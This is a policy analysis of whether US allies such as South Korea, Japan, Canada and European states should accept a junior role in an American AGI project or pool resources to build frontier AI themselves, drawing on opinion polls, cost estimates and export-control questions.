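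South Korea would probably join an American AGI project that offered dependable access and a market for its memory chips, provided it could keep training its own models. Forethought's limit on unapproved training runs would at first restrict Korea less than Japan, because 10,000 Rubin chips running at the same rate as Noetra's cluster would need about eight months to reach 10^27 operations. But the limit would restrict Korea more as soon as it bought more chips, and a government that expects its access to be blocked would be reluctant to ask Washington's permission to train models as a backup.

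## What do people in allied countries think about relying on the United States?

President Lee wants South Korea to prepare for losing American AI, but most South Koreans still trust the United States to some degree. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 57 per cent called it a reliable partner for their country, although only 22 per cent had confidence in President Trump. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally as Fewer Say U.S. Is a Reliable* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures. Pew interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026, so their answers do not reflect the June ban.

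A voter can distrust Trump and still want the American alliance. The same voter may worry about depending on American technology but be unwilling to pay more for a European or Korean product. A government weighing an American offer would need to know which of these attitudes its voters held.

### Trust in Trump and trust in the United States

Pew asked the same questions in all eight of the allied countries below. The figures are percentages of adults.

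| Country | Confident that Trump will do the right thing in world affairs, 2026 | US very or somewhat reliable as a partner, 2021 | Same, 2022 | Same, 2026 | US considers the interests of countries like theirs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 26 | 72 | 82 | 49 | 26 |
| France | 15 | 65 | 62 | 27 | 10 |
| Germany | 16 | 72 | 83 | 39 | 23 |
| Poland | 29 | not asked | 85 | 57 | 22 |
| Japan | 25 | 76 | 76 | 59 | 27 |
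| South Korea | 22 | 58 | 83 | 57 | 21 |
| Canada | 20 | 68 | 83 | 35 | 18 |
| Australia | 18 | 63 | 79 | 37 | 13 |

In each of these countries, more people trust the United States than trust Trump. The gap is widest in South Korea and Japan, at about 35 points, and narrowest in France, at 12. The three countries where most people still call the United States reliable all host American troops and have a hostile nuclear power nearby, which may make people more willing to believe in American protection.

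At least 36 per cent of South Koreans must consider the United States reliable without believing that it takes much account of their country's interests. These people may assume that Washington will stand by them for its own reasons, such as containing China. They could therefore think an American AGI project worth joining even if Washington ran it mainly for its own benefit.

The steep falls since 2022 need careful interpretation. Pew asked that year's question soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the alliance looked unusually valuable. South Korea's 26-point fall almost disappears when measured from 2021, but the falls in Germany, Canada and Australia do not. Pew has also changed its interviewing methods in Poland and Australia. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Wike and colleagues found signs that opinion of the United States worsened in some countries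 as the war went on.

Trust has recovered before. In 2018, during Trump's first term, 19 per cent of Germans said that the United States considered the interests of countries like theirs. That figure rose to 51 per cent in 2021, under President Biden, and 60 per cent in 2023, before falling to 23 per cent. Canada and Britain followed the same pattern, with smaller changes. In a separate analysis, Pew Research Center's *In Trump’s second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked with* finds that opinions of the country and of its leader have also become more closely linked.

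An allied government might therefore expect voters to accept an American project more readily under another president. But the commitment would last longer than one presidency, and its voters have now seen American policy reverse more than once.

### Ally, or necessary partner?

Europeans still want to work with the United States, but few now call it an ally. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports a poll of 19,481 people in 15 European countries, which the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, commissioned in May. The sample included 2,033 people in Britain, 1,501 in France, 2,138 in Germany and 1,570 in Poland. Across the 15 countries, 11 per cent considered the United States an ally, down from 22 per cent in November 2024. Half chose "necessary partner", and a quarter chose rival or adversary.

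Majorities in every country surveyed thought the United States would not support them if they were attacked. That included Poland, where 37 per cent were confident of American help, according to TVP World's *Only 11% of Europeans see US as ally with same values*. Pew found that same spring that 57 per cent of Poles called the United States reliable. The two results are compatible, because someone may rely on Americans for weapons, trade and intelligence but doubt that they would fight Russia.

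The word "ally" causes a similar problem. ECFR defined an ally as a country that shares Europe's interests and values, which is a demanding test. eupinions, a polling project of Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, asked EU citizens to name the EU's most important ally. *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 31 per cent still chose the United States, more than chose any other country, but down from 51 per cent in 2024. In the same survey, 58 per cent said they did not trust the United States, and nearly three in four wanted the EU to "go its own way" after decades of close cooperation with Washington.

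Most respondents to ECFR's poll wanted to depend less on the United States for security, but only 29 per cent liked the idea of replacing NATO with a purely European organisation. Another 28 per cent opposed it, and the rest took no firm view. Poland was the only country where most people wanted to buy more American weapons. Most Europeans also expected relations with the United States to improve after Trump leaves office. Kobzová and Zerka conclude that leaders have public backing for strategic autonomy but would gain little from "hollow anti-Trump posturing".

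### Worry about American technology

A large majority of Europeans say they want to depend less on foreign technology. In February and March 2026, Eurobarometer, the EU's official opinion survey, found that 87 per cent of respondents in Germany wanted the EU to reduce its dependence on digital technology from outside, and 89 per cent wanted it to prioritise investment in technology that Europeans develop and control, according to the Council of the EU. Support for reducing dependence was highest in Sweden, at 88 per cent, according to *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (Trindade Pereira, 2026). The questions did not single out the United States, and some respondents may have been thinking of China.

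Other polls do name American companies. In a survey of six large EU countries for Politico and a consultancy, 84 per cent of respondents did not trust American technology companies with their personal data, and 93 per cent did not trust Chinese ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026). But worrying about privacy is different from worrying about losing access. Someone who dislikes how Google handles personal data might not object to a German ministry using an American model on the ministry's own machines.

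Two YouGov polls, taken a month apart in the same five countries, show how much people's answers depend on the wording of the question. Between 6 and 16 March, YouGov asked more than 1,000 people in each of France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland whether it was a good idea to replace American services such as email, data storage and bank payments with European ones. *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (Scott, 2026) reports that just over 60 per cent said it was and 13 per cent said it was not. Support was lower in Poland, at about 50 per cent, with 38 per cent undecided.

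In April YouGov asked a different question for BSA, a software trade group. It found that 52 per cent of French people, 57 per cent of Germans and 67 per cent of Poles thought Europeans should be able to choose technology providers based anywhere in the world (YouGov, *European Political Monthly Survey Results*, 2026). BSA (2026) calculated that an average of 60 per cent across the five countries surveyed took that view, while 25 per cent would have allowed only providers headquartered in the EU.

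The April result deserves some weight despite who paid for it. Respondents had to assume that every provider followed EU rules, which removed one reason to object to American companies, and the alternative was a ban that few governments have proposed. But the March question favored European services, since it didn't mention price or any loss of quality. Many Europeans probably want good European services to exist and also want to stay free to use American ones.

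They are also unsure whether replacement is possible. In March, 41 per cent called it unrealistic and 40 per cent realistic. Germans were the most pessimistic, with 51 per cent calling it unrealistic, though only 12 per cent thought it a bad idea. The French were more hopeful, with 45 per cent calling it realistic and 32 per cent unrealistic.

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). An AGI project under American rules alone would start with a disadvantage in public confidence, which European involvement in its oversight might reduce. But Pew asked about regulating AI in general, and people may judge a regulator differently from a government that owns the technology.

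### Would people pay for independence?

Fewer Europeans want independence once pollsters mention the cost. Across the EU, 58 per cent told Eurobarometer they would switch to a European digital provider even if it cost more, according to Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026). In Germany, 87 per cent wanted less dependence, but 57 per cent would switch at "slightly higher costs". Eurobarometer didn't specify how much more people would pay, so its result doesn't show how many would still switch if the price rose by 10 per cent or doubled.

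Willingness varies widely between countries. Trindade Pereira reports 76 per cent in Denmark, 73 per cent in Sweden, 45 per cent in Czechia and 35 per cent in Estonia. Estonians' reluctance fits their government's preference for getting American capabilities quickly rather than building European ones. Younger people were more willing than older people, and men more than women.

Even those who would switch often have reasons other than European independence. Asked what would encourage them to switch, half of Europeans chose better security and reliability, 49 per cent protection of personal data, and only 33 per cent less dependence on non-EU countries. YouGov's April poll let people name two things that mattered most when choosing a provider. Between 40 and 47 per cent in each country chose quality, and similar numbers chose price. Between 4 and 14 per cent chose a headquarters "in the EU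 or an allied country". That phrase would also cover many American companies, so even fewer people may have been thinking of European independence.

Actual use suggests even less commitment. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, surveyed 1,004 people by telephone between late February and late March, according to Silicon Saxony's *Bitkom large majority want digital technology software and services from Europe*. Only 6 per cent used European AI applications or chatbots, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports. Some of the others may never have heard of a European chatbot, and some may have tried one and found it worse. Either would be a problem for a government that spent billions on a domestic model and expected its citizens to use it.

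Views on defence spending may be a better guide to what people would sacrifice through taxes. ECFR asked whether governments should put defence ahead of other public spending. Most people in Britain, France and Poland accepted this, but most Germans did not. Support was broader for joint borrowing with other European countries to pay for defence, perhaps because the payments would come later. An allied AI programme would have to compete with defence for that money.

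The June ban may have made people more willing to pay, but Pew, ECFR, Eurobarometer and YouGov had finished their fieldwork before it. The ifo Institute, a German economic research body, surveyed 5,600 firms in July about technological dependence. European Cloud (2026) reports that dependence was highest in data-heavy industries such as advertising, at 70 per cent. This shows how exposed German firms were soon after the ban, but not how willing they were to change supplier, and managers are not a sample of voters.

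### How far this reaches towards an AGI project

None of these surveys appears to have asked whether people want their country to join an American AGI project. A fair question would be hard to write, because respondents would need to know whether their government would get a copy of the model or only remote access to it, what it would pay, and whether it would have to stop building its own. Many would also be hearing the term AGI for the first time, so a pollster's one-sentence explanation could determine the result.

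The technology polls are a rather poor guide to opinion on AGI. There might be no adequate alternative to an AGI, as there is for the email, cloud storage and video calls that the polls cover. People who would accept a slightly worse video service to avoid depending on Microsoft might feel differently if declining the American offer meant worse medical treatment or weaker defences against cyberattack.

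The security polls are more relevant to junior partnership, because in an alliance a country also accepts help from a stronger one it cannot control. Europeans in ECFR's survey want to keep the American partnership and reduce their exposure to it. By analogy, many would probably tolerate a junior role if it left their country with some AI of its own, and resent it otherwise. Japanese and South Korean opinion on American reliability suggests more room for an agreement, but Pew's questions do not show how much people there would give up to avoid depending on American technology. Governments in Canada and Australia, where just over a third of people call the United States reliable, would have to do more persuading.

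All this assumes that the public would pay attention. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey by the polling company Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent of respondents gave neutral or "don't know" answers about the merits of AI. The article calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity issue", meaning that few people vote on it but those who care feel strongly. British opinion is more settled and more hostile, with 46 per cent saying that AI already harms society. An AGI agreement might therefore meet more organised opposition in Britain than in Germany, even though the British trust the United States more than the Germans do.

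### Governments that went ahead, and one that shifted

The European Commission knew what the public thought when it joined Pax Silica. On 17 June 2026, five days after the ban began, its *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress but urges closing* (2026) presented Eurobarometer findings as proof that Europeans were "firmly backing a more autonomous European digital future". The Commission signed the American declaration the following week. The text was non-binding and cost nothing, so few voters would have had a reason to notice.

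South Korea's investment deal is a harder test because it was so expensive. Seoul promised $350 billion in 2025 to limit American tariffs. A few months later, Pew found that only 14 per cent of South Koreans approved of Trump's handling of tariffs, as did 15 per cent of people in Japan, which had promised even more. Pew did not ask whether people approved of their own government's deal, and some may have disliked the tariffs but thought paying was sensible. Both governments judged that refusing would do more harm than agreeing to an unpopular demand. They might reason the same way about an AGI project, especially if Washington tied the offer to tariffs or troops.

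Denmark did change direction somewhat. After Trump threatened to take Greenland, the Danish government set aside 80 million kroner for 2026 to 2029 to reduce its dependence on large technology companies. Johan Linåker of the Swedish research institute RISE, whom Trindade Pereira interviewed, thinks the threats contributed to Danes' strong feelings about digital sovereignty. Danish opinion and policy changed together, but both may have been responding to Trump, rather than policy following opinion.

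The change was small, since 80 million kroner is about 13 kroner per Dane, less than the price of a cup of coffee. In April Denmark also pressed the EU to sign Pax Silica promptly, and in September it opposed strict European preference in defence spending. If Danes, the Europeans most willing to pay for independence, have not moved their government further than this, public opinion alone is unlikely to keep a country with a less determined public out of an American project.

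France has gone further with less public involvement. In January it announced that its officials would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French service by 2027. In a March YouGov poll, 89 per cent of French respondents had heard little or nothing about the plan, although the government had promoted it heavily. French distrust of the United States made the decision politically safe, but voters are unlikely to have demanded a policy that most of them knew little or nothing about. Despite that distrust, France dropped its objection to Pax Silica in June.

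Ministers have this freedom because the public gives the issue little attention. An AGI project could change that, since a contribution of billions would appear in a national budget and a data centre would need a site. Mandate found that 63 per cent of respondents in the United States thought a data centre next door would be bad news, while the figures in the European countries it surveyed were between a third and a half of that. But Kirkwood found that the British public largely opposes the data centres in its government's plans, which suggests that attitudes can harden once people know what is coming.

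### Parties and the elections of 2027

Voters on the populist right view Trump more favourably than other voters in their countries do, but their support is weakening. Pew found that among Italians with a favourable view of Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, the share with confidence in Trump fell from 49 to 30 per cent in a year. In ECFR's survey, supporters of only two parties, Reform UK and Poland's Law and Justice, still saw the United States mainly as an ally. ECFR analysed parties with as few as 90 supporters in the sample, where the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so small differences between parties mean little.

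If Law and Justice did well in Poland's 2027 election, the next Polish government would draw support from voters who favour a close partnership with the United States. Its ministers might accept weaker guarantees than French ministers could, which would make it harder for European countries to bargain as a group.

Sympathy for Trump does not always mean support for relying on American AI. After the June ban, Jordan Bardella of France's National Rally and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders both called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's centrist party, also called for it. The centre and the far right therefore offer French voters similar positions on this issue in April's election.

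## Could allies build frontier AI without the United States?

The most demanding form of AI sovereignty a French candidate could promise is a frontier model that Europe trains itself, alone or with other allies. If this were feasible, allied governments could turn down a poor American offer and still have advanced AI. Together they have enough money, electricity and talent for a serious attempt, but they would have to buy most of the chips from an American company.

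### What a frontier model needs

Chips are the scarcest input. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published at Oxford, puts the AI computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States and 231,000 for China. The allied figure leaves out South Korea and most EU members, but adding them would not close the gap with the United States, which is nearly fourteen to one. Allies control other parts of the chip supply, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials, but none of them yet makes a substitute for Nvidia's processors on the scale required.

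Electricity is easier to find. In *The Moonshot*, an essay he wrote during the June ban, Leicht (2026) proposes spreading data centres across countries with power to spare. He suggests Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal for renewables, and France and Finland for nuclear. But the power would be expensive in much of Europe, where industrial electricity costs roughly twice the American price, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

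Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about the supply of researchers. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left Canada or France long ago and now work in California. Leicht would budget $65 billion over four years to hire about 3,150 people, or more than $20 million each, partly to replace the company shares they would give up by leaving American developers.

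Data should be the smallest obstacle, because most of what developers need is on the public internet. The main expense is paying experts to label and correct examples, and allies could share that cost. They could also contribute records from their hospitals and factories.

How much money the allies need depends on how long they want to keep up. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $480 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They extrapolate from past growth, and their training figures exclude salaries. A developer also pays for many experiments and failed runs before it has a model to sell.

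Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A determined country can therefore build something like last year's best model, but must spend far more to match this year's.

### How large is the spending gap?

Five American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are together expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. The EU's main response is its gigafactories, which are very large data centres for AI. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. The Commission is offering up to €10 billion of public money, roughly half from the EU and the rest from national governments, and seeking at least €20 billion from private investors.

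The American figure is one year's spending, while the European figure covers a building programme that will take years. Much of the capacity the American money buys will serve existing customers instead of training new models, and the European figure leaves out other public supercomputers and private data centres. An allied project would also need to match only one leading developer, since it would not have billions of users to serve at first.

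The EU is also far behind in chips, which are a fairer basis for comparison. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a gigafactory should have about 100,000 processors, while Colossus 2, a single data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, already has some 550,000. Leicht estimates that an allied project would need about 3 million. Seven gigafactories would supply less than a quarter of that, even if the EU gave the project every chip in them.

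The gigafactories will also arrive late. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five by 2027, but Brookings does not expect the first to operate until around mid-2028.

### Four ways to pool resources

No single ally could easily pay for all this, so the serious proposals involve several countries. Leicht wants to build a frontier developer from scratch, while the Oxford blueprint proposes a research partnership. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging existing national efforts into one company, as European governments did with aircraft makers. Brookings suggests pooling only the parts of AI development that need great scale.

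| Design | Members | Cost | Timetable | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht | EU, Canada and Australia first, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited | About $500 billion over four years | A frontier model about two years after launch, if all goes well | Washington will let Nvidia keep selling it chips |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Countries with strong AI research or industry, not named | Tens of billions for infrastructure, with no total | The next few years | Good research choices can make up for less computing |
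| Tan and colleagues | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and others | About $150,000 of computing for a first product, with no total | A first product in three months | Customers will choose it over ChatGPT |
| Brookings | Europe, Japan and South Korea first | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | No overall date | Governments will promise to buy the results |

Leicht's budget is the most detailed, though he claims only to have the right order of magnitude. He allocates $275–300 billion to chips and data centres and $80 billion to maintaining public support, for example through electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. He sets aside $25 billion to buy existing AI companies and about the same to rent computing until the new data centres open. Some of the details are imprecise. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers,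 but at the salaries he gives they would cost less than $5 billion over four years.

Experienced researchers would run the project like a private company, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. Governments would own the shares and could not withdraw their money early, so a country that left would lose its investment. Leicht thinks a cheaper version would be pointless because its model would be too weak to replace American ones. He also thinks governments will refuse to pay, and writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen".

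Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful that allies could build frontier AI cheaply. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. Leicht considers the published costs of Chinese models misleading because they usually cover only the final training run. Those figures leave out earlier experiments, the later training that makes a model useful, and the computing for AI agents that write much of a developer's code. His objection is a good one, and both companies were still behind the frontier.

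The Airbus plan avoids the cost problem at first by starting small. Ten people from two laboratories would adapt existing open models, and the company would train its own later. Each country would then adjust the shared models to its language and run them in local data centres. In a Taipei Times article, Tan and Jacob Taylor estimate that participants could redirect up to 70 per cent of the money they now spend on basic training. They cite Apertus, a Swiss-built model that computing centres in several countries help to run. But running a model together is much easier than training one together, and Amazon, an American company, is one of Apertus's hosts.

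Finding customers may be harder than building the product. Tan and colleagues report that ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the French market. Public AI (2025), the organisation promoting the plan, wrote in September 2025 that it was still incubating the idea. There is no public sign that any government has adopted it since.

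Brookings proposes solving the customer problem through public purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed part of that to shared AI projects, the projects could borrow against the future income. Airbus had such advance orders when it launched its aircraft. Gaia-X, an attempt to build a European cloud, had little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product, and it never produced a rival to the American companies.

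The Brookings plan has a more modest goal than Leicht's. It concentrates on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar services, and would begin with Noetra, Japan's industrial AI project. Yet it would cost a similar amount, because it includes energy, chip production and installing AI in factories. Brookings admits that existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions.

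The four designs also differ on who would join. Brookings relies on Japan and South Korea from the start, but Leicht doubts that either country, or Britain, would reliably stay in. Washington could offer any of them data centres or an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* suggests a narrower group of EU and neighbouring countries, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Japan has so far paid heavily to keep American goodwill, which fits Leicht's doubts. South Korea is more determined to have its own general model, but is building it alone.

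### Are Mistral and Cohere a starting point?

Mistral is the best-known AI developer in the EU, and Cohere is its Canadian counterpart. Both have grown since the June ban. Mistral raised $3.5 billion, largely for data centres, according to The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026). Cohere signed an agreement to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the result a "Canadian-German champion at the AI frontier". Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) reports that Cohere was also discussing funding with the Canadian government.

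These companies remain small by American standards. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one of Musk's clusters, so Mistral's whole funding round would cover less than three months of that rent.

According to Brookings, Mistral also relies increasingly on American companies, using Nvidia's hardware and depending on Microsoft for finance and customers. It still develops models, but it now also hosts other developers' models and sells computing capacity. That may be a sensible business, and a European host would be useful if an American cloud company withdrew its service, but it doesn't bring Europe much closer to a frontier model.

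Leicht would buy companies like these for their staff and expertise but not build the project around them, because he thinks leading researchers no longer believe they can catch up. He also questions the value of any developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, because second-best models will not be enough if Washington restricts access to the best American ones, and if it doesn't, allies can import those and save the money.

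The June ban falls between those two cases because it was brief and a European model several months behind the frontier would have been a good substitute for most users. Leicht's argument is stronger if the cutoff is permanent and the American model is an AGI.

### Canada's search for partners

Canada has tried harder than any other ally to organise the middle powers. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney called on them to form an alliance and argued that the "old order is not coming back". He had less American goodwill to protect than his counterparts in Tokyo or London. In August Canada pulled out of trade talks with the United States.

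The most concrete result on AI is Canada's partnership with Germany. Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, showcased it at a conference in Montreal in September. The two governments promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the Oxford blueprint. Mondaq reports that the money will pay for staff, computing infrastructure under Canadian control and an office in Germany.

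LawZero is trying to develop AI that understands and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. If it worked, allies might have something that American developers lacked. Leicht calls such projects long shots and argues that a company with far more computing power would probably discover a better method first. The funding promised to LawZero is roughly half the cost that Abecassis and colleagues estimate for one leading training run in 2025, so LawZero could test its ideas but would need much more money to compete with GPT or Claude.

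Carney has also proposed an international body to oversee AI, CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports. It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Solomon discussed the proposal with his G7 counterparts on 22 September and said the body would test models before their release. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, nobody had yet launched or announced such a body. It would need American cooperation to test American models, so it would not give Canada an alternative to them.

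Carney made a further announcement on digital sovereignty in Montreal on 29 October. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes Canada's overall approach as combining domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. This is well short of a joint frontier project, and some Canadian analysts prefer it that way. Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* warns against spreading money across Canadian versions of everything, and recommends a few specialities that other countries would hate to lose, such as clean power for data centres and independent testing.

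### Would Washington sell the chips?

A pooled project that ran on Nvidia hardware would remain exposed to American export rules. The Oxford blueprint would in practice rely on American-made chips and assumes continued access to them, but Abecassis and colleagues mention this only in their notes. National projects have the same weakness. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of sovereign AI projects in which about 70 per cent had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

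The United States has already drawn up limits on chip sales to friendly countries. A January 2025 Biden administration rule, which also covered model weights, gave 18 close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. Some allies faced caps and objected. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but the legal powers behind it remain.

Leicht expects American officials to be tempted to use those powers. An administration that had just kept foreigners from using a powerful model would have little reason to sell them the means to build one. He hopes Washington would at first dismiss the project as futile, and that Nvidia, which likes having many customers, would lobby for the sales. If that failed, the allies would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials that American developers and Nvidia need.

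The threat would be weaker in the coalition that Leicht thinks most likely, because that coalition would not include South Korea's memory makers or Japan's suppliers of materials. Brookings opposes such threats and would rather have allies buy chips jointly and stockpile them. A stockpile would help for a time, but the project would need newer chips every year or two to stay near the frontier. Brookings accepts that its measures would not close the gap in computing.

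The project would also need American software at first. AI agents now write much of the code at leading developers, and the project would have none of comparable quality until it had trained its own. Leicht budgets $3 billion for access to American agents during the first 18 months. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones, and the US government could forbid companies to sell this access.

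Allies have accepted large costs for independence before. The United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI could lead to the same duplication. The comparison gives more reason for optimism about allies' political will than about what they would end up with. Galileo took many years, partly because EU members argued over money, but it was still useful when it was finished, whereas an AI model that arrived several years late would be obsolete.

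### Open-weight models as a fallback

Allies that cannot build a frontier model can still download one somewhat behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open-weight or licensed models for its own offices and critical services would cost a government between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost a few million more. This is the only alternative to American models that a medium-sized country could afford alone and set up quickly.

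Estimates of how far these models lag vary by task. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues gave one estimate of more than six months and another, for certain abilities, of about three months. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski regard as evidence that the overall gap can narrow quickly.

The gap was still wide in cyber operations. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in software that runs inside web browsers. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. It completed a full attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would have been smaller for ordinary customers.

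An older or weaker model can still sort security logs, review code and decide which flaws to fix first, but it would be a poor defence against an attacker with a much better one. The lag could also grow if the United States built an AGI in secret. Developers behind the frontier learn a good deal by using the leaders' models and training on the answers, but Leicht points out that they could learn little from a model they were not allowed to use.

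The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China, so allies that relied on them would also depend on China. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing future models, perhaps after somebody used one against Chinese interests. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from a published model. American open models are not always an alternative, since Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses.

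Washington might restrict the Chinese models too. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a joint defence of open models in response to reports in July that it was considering this. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case to officials that same week. If the restrictions applied to allied companies, or to the American websites that distribute the models, the United States would control access to both its own AI and the main substitute.

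Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computing power to run them, though those copies would become less useful as attackers moved to newer models.

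## When does a junior role beat building alone or together?

A stored copy of an open-weight model gives a government a fallback, but not a frontier model. To get a frontier model, the government would have to accept a junior role in the American project or build its own, almost certainly with other allies. The better choice depends mainly on how likely Washington is to withdraw access later and whether the allies could realistically catch up.

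### The case for joining

Belfield writes that allies' "strong preference" would be to support a US-led project. He cites no poll or official statement, and infers this from what allies would face if they refused. In principle they could build their own project with Dutch and East Asian chip suppliers, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian power. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw that protection, they would have to defend themselves or rely on British or French nuclear weapons, and Belfield doubts that either would happen.

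Belfield values an allied project mainly as a bargaining tool. Even one that never caught up would draw chips and researchers away from the American project and slow it down relative to China. This would give Washington a reason to offer decent terms, if it believed the allies might leave.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four routes for a middle power: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing capacity with other countries, or hedging among several suppliers. A country that aligns gets the best technology quickly and pays little towards inventing it. Chatham House thinks this can be the most rational choice for a state with acute security threats or little technical capacity. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner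 in the Stargate data centre programme. The Emirates got no share of control, but it did get infrastructure and access to advanced models, which is a good bargain for a customer.

The disadvantages of aligning with the United States mostly come later. American priorities may change, and the junior partner will have few ways to respond. Chatham House calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access. The junior partner may also have to adopt American standards that conflict with its own, and may lose access to technology and markets in the rival bloc.

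An essay on middle powers in Forethought's newsletter gives an economic reason why access without control might be enough. AI creates value when combined with factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If competition between developers also keeps prices low, much of the gains could go to the countries that use AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

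Both arguments are weaker if allies get an inferior model. An Economist article, reprinted in The Straits Times as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, suggests that the United States may keep the best capabilities for itself, give allies the next best and sell the rest of the world a deliberately limited version. A delay of a few months might do little harm today, since a factory can take two years to turn a new material into a product. But Leicht, interviewed by Reed (2026), expects such delays to do more harm as research and manufacturing speed up. The country with the better model could patent its discoveries first and use each improved product to develop the next.

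### Bargaining power, and when to use it

An ally inside the project needs Washington to keep wanting it there. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises allies to control something that becomes scarcer as intelligence becomes cheap, such as robots, industrial data or the capacity to make medicines and machines. He thinks AI multiplies whatever a country can already do. If an American model doubled the output of every factory that used it, Washington would gain more in a contest with China by letting German and Japanese factories use it too, and might guarantee their access in return.

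The obvious objection is that AGI would also help Americans build their own factories and robots. Leicht answers that comparative advantage has a long history, and that Washington would take a big risk by relying on a few months' lead in AI to expand its industry. This is fairly persuasive for the first years of AGI, because a chip factory takes time to build however clever its designers are. It is much less persuasive for the following decade, which a government signing a long agreement also has to consider.

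Leicht therefore wants allies to negotiate as early as possible. The Forethought essay agrees, because Washington needs allied chips and diplomatic support most while it is unsure of beating China. The essay suggests that allies host data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in the leading companies and become customers too valuable to lose. It proposes that, at a later stage, they keep the ability to destroy American data centres if Washington withdraws access. It advises them against trying to build their own frontier models.

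The main threat the essay proposes is that allies could send their chips and chipmaking machines to China if Washington refused them access. The essay admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider. Japan and South Korea would find it especially hard to make the threat believable, since they depend on American forces partly for protection against China. The Netherlands could make the threat more easily, because ASML already sells to Chinese customers and would like to sell more.

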